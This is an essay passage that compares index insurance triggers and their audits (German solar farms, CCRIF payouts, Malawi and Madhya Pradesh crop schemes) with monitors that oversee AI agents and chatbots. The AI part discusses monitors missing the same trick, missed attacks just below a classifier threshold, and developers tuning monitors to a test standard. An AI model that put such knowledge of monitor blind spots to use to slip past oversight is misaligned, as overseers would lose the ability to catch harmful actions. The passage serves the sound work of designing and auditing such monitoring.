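The index policy and the sharing agreement together cut the volatility of losses by 55 percent in a test using simulated production from 50 German solar farms, assuming that the farms' remaining errors are independent. The agreement also requires every farm to measure and honestly report its losses, which an index was supposed to make unnecessary. This is easy for a solar farm with a meter but hard for a herder with 20 goats.

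AI companies could pool the cost of needless shutdowns in the same way, as long as they did not all rely on the same monitor. Pooling would not help people who are harmed when a monitor fails to raise an alarm.

Layering different instruments can reduce misses. After Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid in full, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported a further $70.8 million from CCRIF's storm policy and a separate payout for heavy rain. The layers matter most when one of them does not pay, as happened after Hurricane Beryl, but the country pays a premium for each one.

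*Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) describes a policy that pays the assessed loss up to a limit, and an index-based amount when the index indicates a loss above that limit. In tests that included US tornado losses, this policy did better than an ordinary one that stops at the limit. However, the index is hard to calibrate because designers have to use very large losses, which are rare.

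For AI oversight, the reverse order may make more sense, with automatic action for small, reversible steps and human judgement for severe ones. Layers of monitoring help most when they fail for different reasons. OpenAI uses several automated layers to monitor its internal agents, but two monitors built on similar models may overlook the same trick. A network provider's warning about an unusually large transfer might reveal a theft that both monitors missed.

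### Checking the index after it goes into use

None of these remedies stays accurate without outcome data. Malawi's drought model, for example, went wrong because farmers had switched to a different kind of maize. The simplest safeguard is to measure the harm at regular intervals in a random sample of places, including places where the trigger did not fire.

Random sampling takes a lot of review time when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million chatbot sessions, a reviewer would read about 100,000 unflagged sessions for each missed attack. Reviewing sessions that scored just below the threshold of 80 is much more efficient. Eight of the ten missed attacks scored between 60 and 80, along with 45,000 harmless sessions, so a reviewer would find one attack in about every 5,600 sessions. The classifier detected nothing unusual in the other two, which scored below 60. Reports from victims,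 the police or other companies are more likely to reveal attacks like these, which may matter most because they show what the index fails to measure.

Automation can remove the data needed for such a check. Indian crop insurance traditionally relied on cutting sample plots to settle claims, which was slow and open to error and manipulation. According to the Centre for Science and Environment, the state of Madhya Pradesh now settles claims entirely on satellite-based estimates. This may well be quicker and harder to manipulate, but if officials stopped cutting sample plots, they would have no independent way to tell when the satellite estimates were wrong. Keeping a small random sample would cost far less than the old system.

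Publishing the results lets outsiders look for misses too. CCRIF's *Covered Area Rainfall Events* (2025) explains why heavy rain in Guatemala on 19 June 2025 did not lead to a payment. The modelled loss was below the trigger, and the rain did not meet the conditions of two additional triggers, one for wet seasons and one for localised events. Readers can compare that explanation with the actual damage. An AI company could publish similar accounts of incidents that did not set off an alarm, though it would have to leave out details that would help attackers.

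An index also needs updating. CCRIF introduced a new risk model for storms and earthquakes in 2019, according to Intelligent Insurer's *CCRIF expands cover and introduces new risk model*. Each update makes old and new error rates harder to compare, and it gives whoever controls the index a chance to change it in their favour. Setting the update dates in advance reduces the temptation to do so. Anthropic, by contrast, decided what its upper weapons threshold meant after testing the model.

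A regulator or donor can also set a minimum standard. MRR Innovation Lab proposes one for index insurance that would include the right to an audit. Flatnes and colleagues suggest a measure based on farmers' welfare, on which a score above 1 means the policy leaves farmers worse off than having no insurance. A regulator could refuse to approve any policy that scores above 1, though it would need yield records to calculate the score.

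A comparable standard for an AI monitor would specify the target outcome and limit how often the monitor could miss it or trigger without it. The developer would then have a reason to tune the monitor to the test, so an outside tester would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. This would make the standard more expensive to run, and the expense would burden small developers most.
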